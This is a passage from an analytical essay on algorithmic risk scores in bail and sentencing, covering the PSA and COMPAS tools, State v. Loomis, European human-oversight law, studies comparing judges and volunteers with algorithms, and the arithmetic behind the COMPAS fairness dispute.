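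This argument applies better to bail than to sentencing, because a bail judge is supposed to decide mainly on risk, while a sentencing judge also considers blame, remorse and what the crime deserves. Ludwig and Mullainathan warn that a tool can distort a decision by predicting only one of the factors that matter, which they call omitted payoff bias.

### The case the rule misses

A rule can use only the facts its builders chose to record, so the PSA can't take Lewis's stay in hospital into account. Critics of mechanical prediction think such cases are common enough that a judge is needed.

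The Harris County study gives this objection some support. Manchanda and colleagues read the paperwork for 100 of the decisions that no good tree could predict. Some were clerical errors, such as a form with two incompatible boxes ticked. In others, the magistrate knew something that wasn't in the data. One magistrate released a man who said he had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere. In another example, two defendants faced the same family assault charge. The one who had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle got a personal bond, but the one who had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their three-month-old child did not.

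Supporters can accept all of this and still let judges override the algorithm. But extra information can also mislead. A judge can see both Lewis's hospital record and his unkempt hair, and the PSA contains neither. Ludwig and Mullainathan say algorithms learn from a "longer" dataset, with more past cases, and judges from a "wider" one, with more facts about each case. They think the question of when the wider view helps is unsolved. The early evidence is discouraging for judges. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90 per cent of the judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

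A judge can separate the hospital record from the hair by asking what makes this defendant different from the past cases behind the score. The Computing Community Consortium's *National Institute of Justice RFI Response* (2024) recommends that judges consider such individual evidence from both sides. The hospital record would qualify because it changes what a judge can infer about Lewis from the missed hearing. The missed hearing itself would not qualify, because the PSA has already counted it. This is a good answer to the objection if a lawyer has time to find the hospital record and the hearing is long enough to discuss it.

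### Correcting a rule

If a county decides that the PSA gives too many points for a pending charge, it can change the number and test the new version on old cases, but it can't do the same with a judge's instinct. Manchanda and colleagues needed thousands of decisions and several machine-learning methods to learn that being African American was among the 15 most important variables for 12 of the 21 magistrates. Their result does not show whether those magistrates were reacting to race or to an unrecorded factor correlated with race. An appeal can correct a single ruling, but higher courts usually defer to the judge who made it.

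In 2019, New York replaced a flawed tool for recommending which defendants to release. The old tool, from 2003, recommended release for 32 per cent of Black defendants and 41 per cent of white defendants. The new one recommended it for 83.9 per cent of Black defendants and 83.5 per cent of white defendants. The city had also chosen a much more generous threshold, but the racial gap in recommendations almost disappeared. Judges then released white defendants at a rate 3 percentage points higher than that for Black defendants.

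Ludwig and Mullainathan think builders could go further by letting a tool take account of race. Suppose half the arrests of minority residents in a city are false, and none of the arrests of white residents are. Without data on defendants' race, a tool must treat every arrest as equally informative, but with that data it could learn to give less weight to arrests of minority residents. Current discrimination law, written with human bias in mind, may forbid this.

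This depends on publication, so it does not help anyone with a COMPAS score. It also depends on someone checking the tool, and New York's courts used the 2003 tool for 16 years. Ludwig and Mullainathan concede that the American record is disappointing, with many tools no more accurate than judges and some that changed decisions only briefly. They blame poor construction and point out that, unlike a drug company, a company selling an algorithm to a court does not have to prove that its product works. Their explanation is plausible, but it means that being easy to fix has so far not been enough to get algorithms fixed.

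### Who chooses the threshold

Supporters also claim that prediction tools can give the public more power. Without a tool, each judge decides privately how much risk is too much. If a tool is published, voters can see and debate the outcome it predicts, its inputs and its threshold. Sunstein argues that if an algorithm predicts better than judges do, a community can set the threshold to reduce crime, jail fewer people or do some of each, and he regards this as a political choice.

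However, officials usually make that choice. According to Ludwig and Mullainathan, thresholds are sometimes set by the tool's builders, sometimes by government agencies and sometimes by both together. New York's process was more open. Luminosity and the University of Chicago's Crime Lab New York, which led the work, describe it in *Updating the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Release Assessment* (2020). They held a public meeting at the start, consulted judges, prosecutors and defenders, and sought comments from community groups and people the tool would affect. As they finished, state legislators passed a law requiring such tools to be free from discrimination and regularly revalidated. But the city government set the release thresholds.

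One of the resulting choices is questionable. The tool scores people from 0 to 25, with higher scores for those more likely to return to court. For scores from 12 to 18, its recommendation depends on the charge, and people accused of violent felonies need a higher score to be recommended for release. People with those charges are in fact more likely than others to return, so Goh and colleagues attribute the stricter rule to an assumption about what judges will want. The designers seem to have written something very like Current Offense Bias into the rule.

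Because the thresholds are public, outside researchers could find this problem and the city could correct it. Harris County's voters could do less about the private rules of the magistrates the county hires. Still, the critics in New York were specialists with access to 251,917 case records. Residents can object to a published threshold, but they gain power over it only if someone they can vote out has to answer the objection.

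Alex Chohlas-Wood, a former director of analytics at the New York police, wants to use AI to help with reform. In *AI to Advance Criminal Justice Reform* (November 2026), he argues that reforms stall partly because they require overstretched staff to examine more information. His earlier article *How To Deploy AI To Improve Policing in New York* (2026) suggests software that searches body-camera footage for good and bad conduct and sends short clips to a supervisor. As of 2019, the department was storing about two years' worth of video every week, far more than its staff could watch. The software would scrutinize officers instead of defendants, and could give the public more control over the police. But the department announced a trial of such software in 2023 and, according to Chohlas-Wood, has told the public nothing about the results.

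### Forecasts that bring help

*Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2022) uses Chicago police records on almost 644,000 people to predict who would be shot in the next 18 months. Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, almost 17 per cent were shot, compared with 0.2 per cent of all Chicagoans. The researchers calculate that a programme that halved this group's risk would be worth up to $190,900 per person.

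The researchers predicted victims rather than arrests because police often don't catch the shooter, and police decisions affect records of who was shot much less than they affect arrest records. The model's average predictions were close to the actual rates across racial groups. But it missed people with little police contact, and the 4,244 people with the highest predicted risk included almost no women.

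About 83 per cent of the top 500 were not shot during the period. If the forecast leads to a job offer, a mistake only wastes a place someone else could have used. Heller and colleagues advise against using the predictions to direct policing, because mistakes would do more harm there and because they have no evidence that likely victims are also likely offenders.

A closely related model helped choose men for READI Chicago, which offered an 18-month job with cognitive behavioural therapy. The men could refuse, and the programme gave the police no information about them. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial of the programme with 2,456 men, some referred by the algorithm and others by people such as community outreach workers. The algorithm found men in great danger, but they responded less to the programme than the men the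 outreach workers chose. The outreach workers seem to have picked men who were likely to accept the offer, and most of those men did not respond to the programme either. The fall in serious violence came from the men whom outreach workers had chosen and the algorithm had also rated as high risk.

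## The case for letting tools advise while people decide

Most courts and legislatures hope judges will work with risk scores the way outreach workers work with the algorithm in READI Chicago. They allow a score to inform a decision as long as a person makes the decision and answers for it. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin found that Kentucky required sentencing judges to consider a risk assessment and that Washington required it if one was available. Indiana's highest court had ruled in 2010 that a score could help a judge decide how an offender serves a sentence but not how long the sentence is.

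This compromise offers something to both sides. The judge can learn from the PSA how defendants similar to Lewis behaved, and can also hear from his lawyer about the hospital. But it works only if the judge actually makes the decision, and in *Loomis* it was hard to tell whether that judge had.

### *State v. Loomis*

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis said he had driven it only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without the owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the other three charges, but a Wisconsin procedure still let the judge consider them at sentencing, and the judge did not believe Loomis's version.

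The presentence report included COMPAS scores that put Loomis at high risk on all three scales: pretrial, general and violent reoffending. It cautioned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison, but the prosecutor cited the scores as grounds for the sentence. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". He imposed six years in prison and five more under supervision.

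Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process. The judge refused and said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence without dissent.

Loomis first argued that he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula. The court answered that he had seen the same report as the judge, could correct any of the 21 listed answers about his record, and could argue that the scores were wrong. This is only a partial answer, because a defendant who can prove that he has 11 previous arrests rather than 12 still can't prove that COMPAS gives arrests too much weight.

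He also claimed a right to an individualised sentence. The court agreed that a sentence determined by group data would raise due process problems, but held that a score considered alongside other facts gives the judge more information about the individual. His third claim concerned gender. Because the formula was secret, the two sides could not agree whether COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor or only compared men with other men. The court held that using gender made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender.

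The court did limit what judges may do with the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. Nor may a score be the determining factor in deciding whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision. Judges must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any presentence report with a COMPAS assessment must state these limits and give five warnings:

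- The company has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating.
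- Its developers intended COMPAS for corrections officials' decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The limits are hard to apply together. The court also lets judges use a low score to divert someone from prison. If two burglars would both otherwise go to prison and the judge diverts only the one with the low score, the other goes to prison partly because his score was high. The court doesn't explain how a judge could use low scores to divert some people without using high scores to imprison others.

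It is also hard to tell whether a judge has obeyed them. The trial judge had named the risk tools among his reasons, yet the Supreme Court concluded that he gave them little or no weight, partly because he later said the sentence would have been the same without them. Any judge can say that, and a judge anchored by the score would sincerely believe it. In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Roggensack tried to clarify the rule by saying that judges may "consider" COMPAS, meaning weigh it with other factors, but may not "rely" on it, meaning depend on it. However, a transcript may not show which of these a judge did.

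Justice Abrahamson, who also agreed with the result, wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She said that the court had repeatedly asked at oral argument how COMPAS worked and received few answers. The court had also refused Northpointe's request to file a brief. Trial judges now had to decide how much weight to give a tool that the state's highest court had struggled to understand. Freeman (2016) argued in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the ruling failed to protect due process. The US Supreme Court asked the federal government for its views and declined to hear the case in June 2017 (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*).

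### Human oversight in European law

European lawmakers have tried to regulate the human's role in decisions more directly. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's conduct on automated profiling of their personality. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) now gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a significant decision based "solely" on automated processing. Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive covers such decisions by police and criminal justice authorities.

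Because the rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, it might seem easy to avoid by having a clerk approve everything the computer recommends. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, warns in its consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) that a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers have no room to consider facts that the algorithm leaves out. In one of its examples, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker who clocked in late, and a reviewer notices that he had a dentist's appointment that day.

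In another example, a recruiter leaves an interview doubting that the candidate can lead. The algorithm has given the candidate a 9, and the recruiter begins to question her own judgement because she cannot express it as precisely. A judge who finds Lewis trustworthy but sees a 5 on his sheet could have the same trouble. The AP does not assume that the human is right, since reviewers have biases of their own and may struggle to consider many facts at once.

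The Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP) published its final guidance on meaningful human intervention on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. The guidance offers organisations questions to ask about their staff, technology, procedures and governance. It is relevant to Dutch probation officers, who use risk scores when advising courts. Agencies may also have to prove that their reviews are meaningful. In a policy response, the Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, reported the AP's concern that human review of cases selected by the tax authority's systems was not always meaningful, or that the tax authority had not been able to show that it was.

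The European Union's AI Act adds duties for the companies that build high-risk systems, a category that includes many police risk tools outside the Act's ban on predicting offending solely from profiling. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14*, they must design each system so that the people overseeing it can do five things, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
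- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- stop the system safely

The online guide *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that agencies using the system must ensure these people have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. None of this applies to police tools yet. The rules for high-risk uses of that kind take effect on 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

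Article 14 concerns what overseers are able to do, so a system could comply by having a working override button that nobody ever presses. Overseers can also be aware of automation bias without resisting it. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But European or national law can waive this rule for policing, and it never applied to risk scores.

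### Huq on the right to a human decision

Huq doubts that people should have a right to a human decision. He argues that no decision comes purely from a machine, because engineers choose the model and the training data, and other people maintain the system. In his view, the right makes sense only as a requirement that a person exercise judgement after the tool has classified the individual.

He then rejects the main arguments for it. If machines can make fewer errors than people, the law should encourage better machines, not replace them with humans. Secrecy is not a decisive difference either, because nobody can inspect a judge's mind. Huq gives more weight to the argument that human involvement may restrain state power by making each use of it slower and more expensive. But whether that is good depends on what the state is doing. He thinks regular audits and direct limits on the state's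 power would work better than a right that scattered, vulnerable individuals must invoke. He instead proposes a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision", from a tool that uses sound data, meets industry standards and respects due process, privacy and equality.

This proposal leaves judges with more to do than it first appears. Huq would not use machines for decisions that have an ethical component, or for those where no measurable outcome captures what matters. A sentence depends partly on blame, so a person would still have to choose it, perhaps with the help of a forecast, which is close to the rule in *Loomis*. His argument for machine decisions is stronger at bail hearings, where the judge mainly has to predict.

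Even there, a tool could be accurate on average and still count Lewis's hospital stay as a missed hearing. He needs someone who can listen to his explanation and change the result. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object more broadly that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that comparisons of human and machine error overlook. Huq could reply that an appeal would be enough for Lewis, and that a person need not decide every case from the start. But if Lewis has to wait in jail for the appeal, winning it won't give him back those days.

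### What it takes for a person to decide

For a judge to be the one deciding, she needs at least five things: authority to depart from the score, information that did not come from the tool, time, an understanding of how the tool works, and no penalty for departing. In May 2026, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, published a *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* that suggests ways to test most of them. It is meant for self-assessment, not for judging legal compliance, but courts could adapt much of it. The table applies tests drawn from the EDPS and AP documents to Lewis's case.

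| Condition | What an outsider could check | How Lewis's judge might fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Do the written duties state that the reviewer may override? | Only a senior judge can approve a lower release level |
| Independent information | Can the reviewer obtain facts the tool lacks? | The hospital record is not in the file |
| Time | Is there a maximum workload? | She has three minutes for each defendant |
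| Understanding | Does training cover known failures? | She doesn't know that a hospital stay counts as a missed hearing |
| No penalty | Can reviewers intervene without reprisal? | Her court criticises judges with high override rates |

A judge who lacks any one of these may be unable to use the others. If she has only three minutes per case, full legal authority to override the PSA will not help her find the hospital record.

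A judge also needs independent information before the score can anchor her judgement. A court could ask judges to write down a provisional decision before they open the score sheet, and then record whether the score changed that decision. This would not eliminate anchoring, but it would leave some evidence of the score's effect. Similarly, the EDPS recommends testing reviewers' decisions from time to time without the system's help.

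The penalty for departing from the tool's advice may be unofficial. If Lewis's judge releases him against that advice and he robs someone, she will have to explain why she ignored it, but probably nobody will ask her to explain if she follows it and he loses his job because he is in jail. Requiring reasons only for overrides adds to this imbalance. *Loomis*, by contrast, requires a judge who considers the score to give independent reasons for the sentence. Requiring reasons whether or not the judge agrees with the tool would be fairer, but it would take time she may not have.

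The EDPS suggests recording every override, auditing a sample of decisions (10 per cent, for example) and occasionally planting errors to see whether reviewers notice them. It allows planted errors only where they do not affect anyone, so a court would have to use mock cases. It also warns that a system should not be in use if it frequently needs human correction to work properly. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin noted that the state's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with COMPAS in about one case in ten. That could be too often by the EDPS's standard, though the EDPS sets no threshold.

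### When the overseer cannot oversee

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and finds that people are unable to perform the required oversight, but that the policies still make flawed tools look acceptable. An agency can answer almost any complaint about its algorithm by saying that an official is free to ignore the algorithm's advice.

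*Loomis* is open to this criticism. The court noted that COMPAS's weights were secret, that its scores might be racially skewed, and that it lacked a local validation study, but allowed its use on the understanding that judges would bear these problems in mind. Yet a judge cannot tell from the warning about minority defendants whether the score in front of her is too high, or by how much. She can ignore the warning or guess at a correction, and neither makes the score more reliable.

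Green wants to move the burden from the individual official to the institution. Before adopting a tool, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all for the decision in question, and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the agency's case. Unlike the *Loomis* warnings, this would give residents a say, though it would help only if the review were more than another formality.

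Human oversight can also be unfair to the overseer. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the person in charge of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When the system fails, the nearest human takes the blame, even if that person had little control over it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed only that operators had sent a signal to close a valve. The valve was stuck open, and the operators, who misread the situation, received much of the blame.

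A bail judge can end up in a similar position. If a defendant with a low score commits a murder after release, the public is likely to blame the judge who signed the order rather than the committee that set the thresholds. Since mistaken detentions rarely come to light, fear of blame may push judges towards detention, whatever the tool recommends. But judges can also use a score to deflect blame. In both cases, the person held responsible may not be the one who could have prevented the mistake.

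People outside academia share these concerns. Some respondents to the AP's draft warned against blaming individual reviewers for errors that began with an organisation's wider choices, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*. They added that a reviewer's involvement can make a system appear legitimate while making it less accountable.

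### Giving the human a definite job

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price accept much of this criticism in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), but they think lawmakers should design the human role better rather than abandon it. Laws often require a human without specifying what the human is for. The person might be there to correct errors, take over in an emergency, explain the decision, treat the individual with dignity, accept responsibility or slow the process down. A human and a machine working together can also fail in ways that neither would alone, so regulators need to examine the combination as well as each part.

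Different jobs require different conditions. Correcting errors in Lewis's record requires access to court files and time to read them, but a clerk could do this before the hearing. The person who listens to Lewis must meet him, but doesn't need to understand logistic regression. The person who takes responsibility for the result needs the power to change it. A judge who has to do all of this alone in three minutes will probably do none of it well.

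This answers Elish's objection better than Green's. Once a court has written down what the judge can and cannot control, it is harder to blame her for a bad threshold. But some jobs may be impossible however carefully the court describes them. For example, a judge cannot correct a COMPAS score for racial disparity, however much time she has, if nobody has told her how large the disparity is. The people who build and test the tool should make that correction.

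Green would make agencies prove that their oversight works before they adopt a tool. Defenders of oversight can accept his demand for evidence and still disagree with him about what to do until it arrives. Many courts adopted their tools years ago, and withdrawing them would return defendants to each judge's private rules. A county that already uses the PSA could keep using it to recommend release, but not let a high score count towards detention until the county has shown that its judges catch cases like Lewis's. This would resemble the diversion that *Loomis* permits and would raise the same problem, because a judge who knows that a low score favours release may notice when a defendant doesn't have one.

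## Do the tools predict better than people?

Giving a risk score more weight than a judge's impression makes sense only if the score predicts better. This is hard to check because courts record what judges decide, not what they expect defendants to do. Much of the research on accuracy therefore leaves judges out and measures only how well the scores match what people later did.

### How well the tools do on their own

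Researchers usually report a tool's accuracy as its AUC, short for "area under the curve". This is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool would reach 1. Suppose police later rearrest three defendants whose PSA scores were 5, 4 and 2, but not two others who scored 3 and 1. There are six ways to pair someone who was rearrested with someone who was not. The rearrested person had the higher score in every pair except the 2 and the 3, so the tool's AUC is five sixths, or about 0.83.

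The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot show whether a tool is well calibrated, meaning that its percentages match how often people reoffend. Among people given a 10 per cent risk by a well-calibrated tool, about 10 per cent will reoffend. If a tool doubled every risk estimate, its AUC would stay the same, but a judge who believed the percentages might jail far too many people.

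*Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 in independent studies of more than 500 people. With smaller studies included, the range was from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.82.

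The pretrial review calls its results "good to excellent" and the sentencing review calls its own "poor to moderate", although the main ranges overlap almost completely. No agreed scale defines which AUC values count as good or poor. Northpointe has cited a rule of thumb that 0.70 or more is satisfactory and 0.60 to 0.70 is low to moderate, and many of the tools fall short of satisfactory by that standard. At 0.70, a tool would rank three in every ten pairs in the wrong order.

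The quality of the evidence is a bigger worry than the labels. Fazel and colleagues judged 14 of their 16 main studies to be at high risk of bias, partly because of poor statistical methods. Studies tended to report better results when they were small or when the tool's developers were among the authors. For two of the 11 tools, only the developers had published a suitable test. Only two of the 36 studies in the full review reported calibration, both for Static-99, which predicts sexual reoffending. In one, the tool predicted nearly twice as many reoffenders as there were.

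### Volunteers against COMPAS

A tool with an AUC of 0.70 could still predict better than any person. Psychologists have compared statistical and expert predictions for decades, and the statistical ones have usually been at least as accurate. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) cites a compilation of 48 comparisons in which statistical methods did better in 52 per cent, the two performed similarly in 38 per cent, and experts did better in 10 per cent.

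Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, seemed to show that COMPAS was an exception. They recruited 400 people online and gave each of them short descriptions of 50 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, including age, sex, current charge and previous offences. Participants guessed whether each defendant would reoffend within two years, and on average were right 62 per cent of the time. Pooling several people's guesses about the same defendant raised accuracy to 67 per cent, against 65.2 per cent for COMPAS, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). A formula with only two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS.

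The company that sells COMPAS, equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk score uses only six inputs and that most of the 137 questionnaire items assess people's needs. It also suspected that the researchers had built and tested their two-input formula on the same data, which would make the formula look more accurate than it is. But if the risk score uses only six inputs, it is less surprising that a formula with two could come close to its accuracy.

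After each guess, the researchers told the volunteers whether it was right, an advantage that judges lack. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with 645 people and gave only some of them this feedback. They used the original data and three other sets of cases.

| Broward County cases | Share rearrested | People with feedback | People without feedback | COMPAS |
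|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rearrest | 48% | 64% correct | 62% correct | 65% correct |
| Violent rearrest | 11% | 83% correct | 60% correct | 89% correct |

Feedback made little difference in the original task but helped a great deal when the outcome was rare. The researchers had repeatedly told participants how few defendants were rearrested for violence, yet people without feedback still predicted it far too often. Those who saw the answers learned from experience that most defendants do not commit another violent crime, though they never matched COMPAS. In the original task, nearly half the defendants reoffended, so a tendency to overpredict reoffending reduced accuracy much less. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say Dressel and Farid's volunteers probably did well because of the feedback. The two-point difference in the first row suggests that the balanced set of cases mattered at least as much.

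A bail judge's situation is more like that of the people who got no feedback. She may not learn that someone she released missed a hearing until months later, if at all. She also works with police reports, lawyers' arguments and the defendant's manner, which are much messier than a one-paragraph summary.

The 89 per cent for COMPAS is no better than the score from predicting that nobody would be rearrested for violence. Lin and colleagues therefore also tested how well people and tools ranked cases by risk. In one set of cases, 9 per cent of people later returned to prison or jail, and participants read about 15 risk factors, including work and drug use. The half they ranked riskiest contained 58 per cent of those who returned, barely better than the 50 per cent expected from chance. The riskiest half according to the LSI-R, a widely used risk questionnaire, contained 74 per cent of them,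 and the researchers' own model reached 80 per cent. Participants had done about as well as the tools when given only five facts, but the extra information hardly improved their rankings, while it did improve the model's.

Scientific American reported that researchers from the earlier study contested these results, though neither side thought people or algorithms were close to perfect. A more basic limit is that the participants were volunteers, not judges. Experience might make judges better at predicting, or it might only make them more confident.

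### Learning from lenient judges

Comparing a tool with real judges is hard because the records are incomplete. If Lewis's judge jails him, nobody will find out whether he would have come to court. A simulation of Virginia's sentencing tool by Stevenson and Doleac assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score. That assumption would be wrong if, for example, the judge jailed Lewis because Lewis had told a friend in the corridor that he was leaving the state. The released defendants with his score made no such remarks, so their record would make him look safer than he is. It would also make a tool that would have released him look better than it is.

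Comparing tools with judges is also difficult because a judge may jail someone with a low risk of reoffending for reasons other than a bad prediction. This is less of a problem at bail hearings, where judges are supposed to decide mainly on risk.

Random assignment of cases to judges helps to show how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Suppose a court randomly assigns 1,000 defendants to a lenient judge and 1,000 to a strict one, so that the two groups are alike on average. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 miss court, and the strict judge releases 800, of whom 150 do. The strict judge prevents about 30 missed hearings by jailing 100 more people.

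An algorithm could choose 100 people to jail from the 900 whom the lenient judge released, and the records show what all 900 did. If 60 of those 100 missed court, the algorithm would have prevented twice as many missed hearings as the strict judge while jailing the same number of people. We would have to guess only what the 100 defendants detained by the lenient judge would have done, and this comparison doesn't depend on that.

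*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used differences in leniency in this way to study bail in New York City. Sunstein's claim that an algorithm could jail 41.9 per cent fewer people with no more crime comes from its simulation. The same algorithm could instead have cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent while jailing the same number of people. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court, though violent crime also fell in the simulation. Racial disparities in jailing could shrink at the same time.

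Judges in the study released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 per cent at nearly the same rate as those with a predicted risk of 48 per cent. Stricter judges jailed additional people from across the range of risk, rather than starting with the riskiest of those who would otherwise have gone free. A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges themselves. Such a model learns how judges usually decide on a given set of facts and leaves out day-to-day variation, so part of the judges' error was probably inconsistency.

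Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume a good deal about what judges want and know. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, assumed less and tested each New York judge separately. The test compares defendants of the same race, in case a judge treats races differently on purpose. A judge fails if some of the defendants she released missed court more often than those she jailed could have, given the limits set by other judges' cases. Her decisions then cannot reflect accurate predictions, even if she had private information or an unusually strong dislike of jail. At least 20 per cent of the judges failed, and the others may have made mistakes that the test could not detect.

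The judges who failed reacted too little to the difference between clearly safe and clearly risky defendants. In Rambachan's 2022 working paper, letting an algorithm decide only the cases at those two extremes was never worse than the judges' decisions and improved results by up to 20 per cent, on a measure that combines missed hearings with the number of people jailed. Letting it decide every case had mixed effects, and results could be up to 25 per cent worse than the judges', depending on how much weight the measure gave to jail relative to missed hearings. These are worst-case estimates, because nobody knows whether the jailed defendants would have missed their hearings if released, so full automation might do better in practice. Even so, the results support correcting judges at the extremes much more than replacing them.

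Neither study tested a tool that courts use. Kleinberg and colleagues built their algorithm from a long sequence of decision trees, each correcting the errors of earlier ones, whereas the PSA, which courts do use, adds up points for nine facts about a defendant. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in a Wisconsin trial, the PSA's recommendations misclassified more people than judges working alone did, and wrongly treated more people as risky. New York's judges seem to predict worse than a good algorithm could, but this doesn't show that a given county's tool is good enough to correct its judges.

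### The COMPAS dispute

A tool that is accurate for defendants overall can still be less accurate for some groups. Desmarais and colleagues found that pretrial tools generally predicted about equally well across racial groups, though three comparisons showed notably weaker predictions for defendants of colour. But the best-known argument about race and risk scores was over how to define "equally well".

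ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) compared the scores of 7,214 defendants in Broward County with their records over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28 per cent of black defendants and 48 per cent of white defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants.

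Northpointe answered that a flag predicted reoffending about equally well for both races. ProPublica's own figures support this, since the tool's precision (the share of flagged defendants who reoffended) was 63 per cent for black defendants and 59 per cent for white defendants.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identifies a mistake in how ProPublica assembled its data. It finds that correcting the mistake lowers the two-year reoffending rate from 45.1 per cent to 36.2 per cent but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates. The correction therefore did not resolve the dispute, in which both sides had described the tool accurately.

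*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows arithmetically how they could both be right. In a hypothetical case with two groups of 1,000 people, 20 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B will reoffend. The tool has a precision of 0.5 in both groups, so half the people it flags reoffend. It also has the same miss rate in both, failing to flag 40 per cent of reoffenders.

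| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 200 | 400 |
| Flagged, and reoffend (60% of reoffenders) | 120 | 240 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend (equal number, as precision is 0.5) | 120 | 240 |
| Everyone who does not reoffend | 800 | 600 |
| **False positive rate** | **15%** | **40%** |

Group B has twice as many reoffenders for the tool to catch, so at the same precision it also has twice as many false positives. Those false positives come from a smaller pool of people who will not reoffend. In general, if p is the share of a group who reoffend, v the precision and m the miss rate:

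false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

When v and m are the same for both groups, only p/(1 − p) differs. It is 0.25 for group A and 0.67 for group B. The false positive rates can then match only if the groups reoffend equally often or the tool makes no false positives.

A tool could have equal false positive rates if it missed more reoffenders in group B or if its precision differed between the groups. To bring group B's rate down to 15 per cent while keeping precision at 0.5, it could flag only 90 of the group's reoffenders, missing 78 per cent instead of 40 per cent. If it instead kept both error rates equal, with 15 per cent false positives and 40 per cent of reoffenders missed, half of those flagged in group A would reoffend, compared with 73 per cent in group B. A judge who treated every flag alike would then be jailing people from group A on weaker evidence.

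In the Broward County data, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova found large gaps in the error rates even at a higher threshold than ProPublica's, which some critics thought was too low. The conflict would remain without COMPAS, because the same equation applies to a judge who sorts defendants into risky and safe in her head, although nobody can usually calculate her error rates.

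The equation takes the two reoffending rates as given, but they are rates of rearrest, which depend partly on policing. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai find in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) that models like COMPAS add to the racial bias already in the data, and that correcting for it need not make predictions of actual crime worse. A correction that appears to reduce accuracy when measured against arrests might therefore do little or no harm to public safety. This is a serious objection to treating the trade-off as fixed. But nobody can measure how much of the gap between 51 and 39 per cent comes from policing, and any remaining difference in true offending would leave some of the conflict in place.

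### The choice that remains

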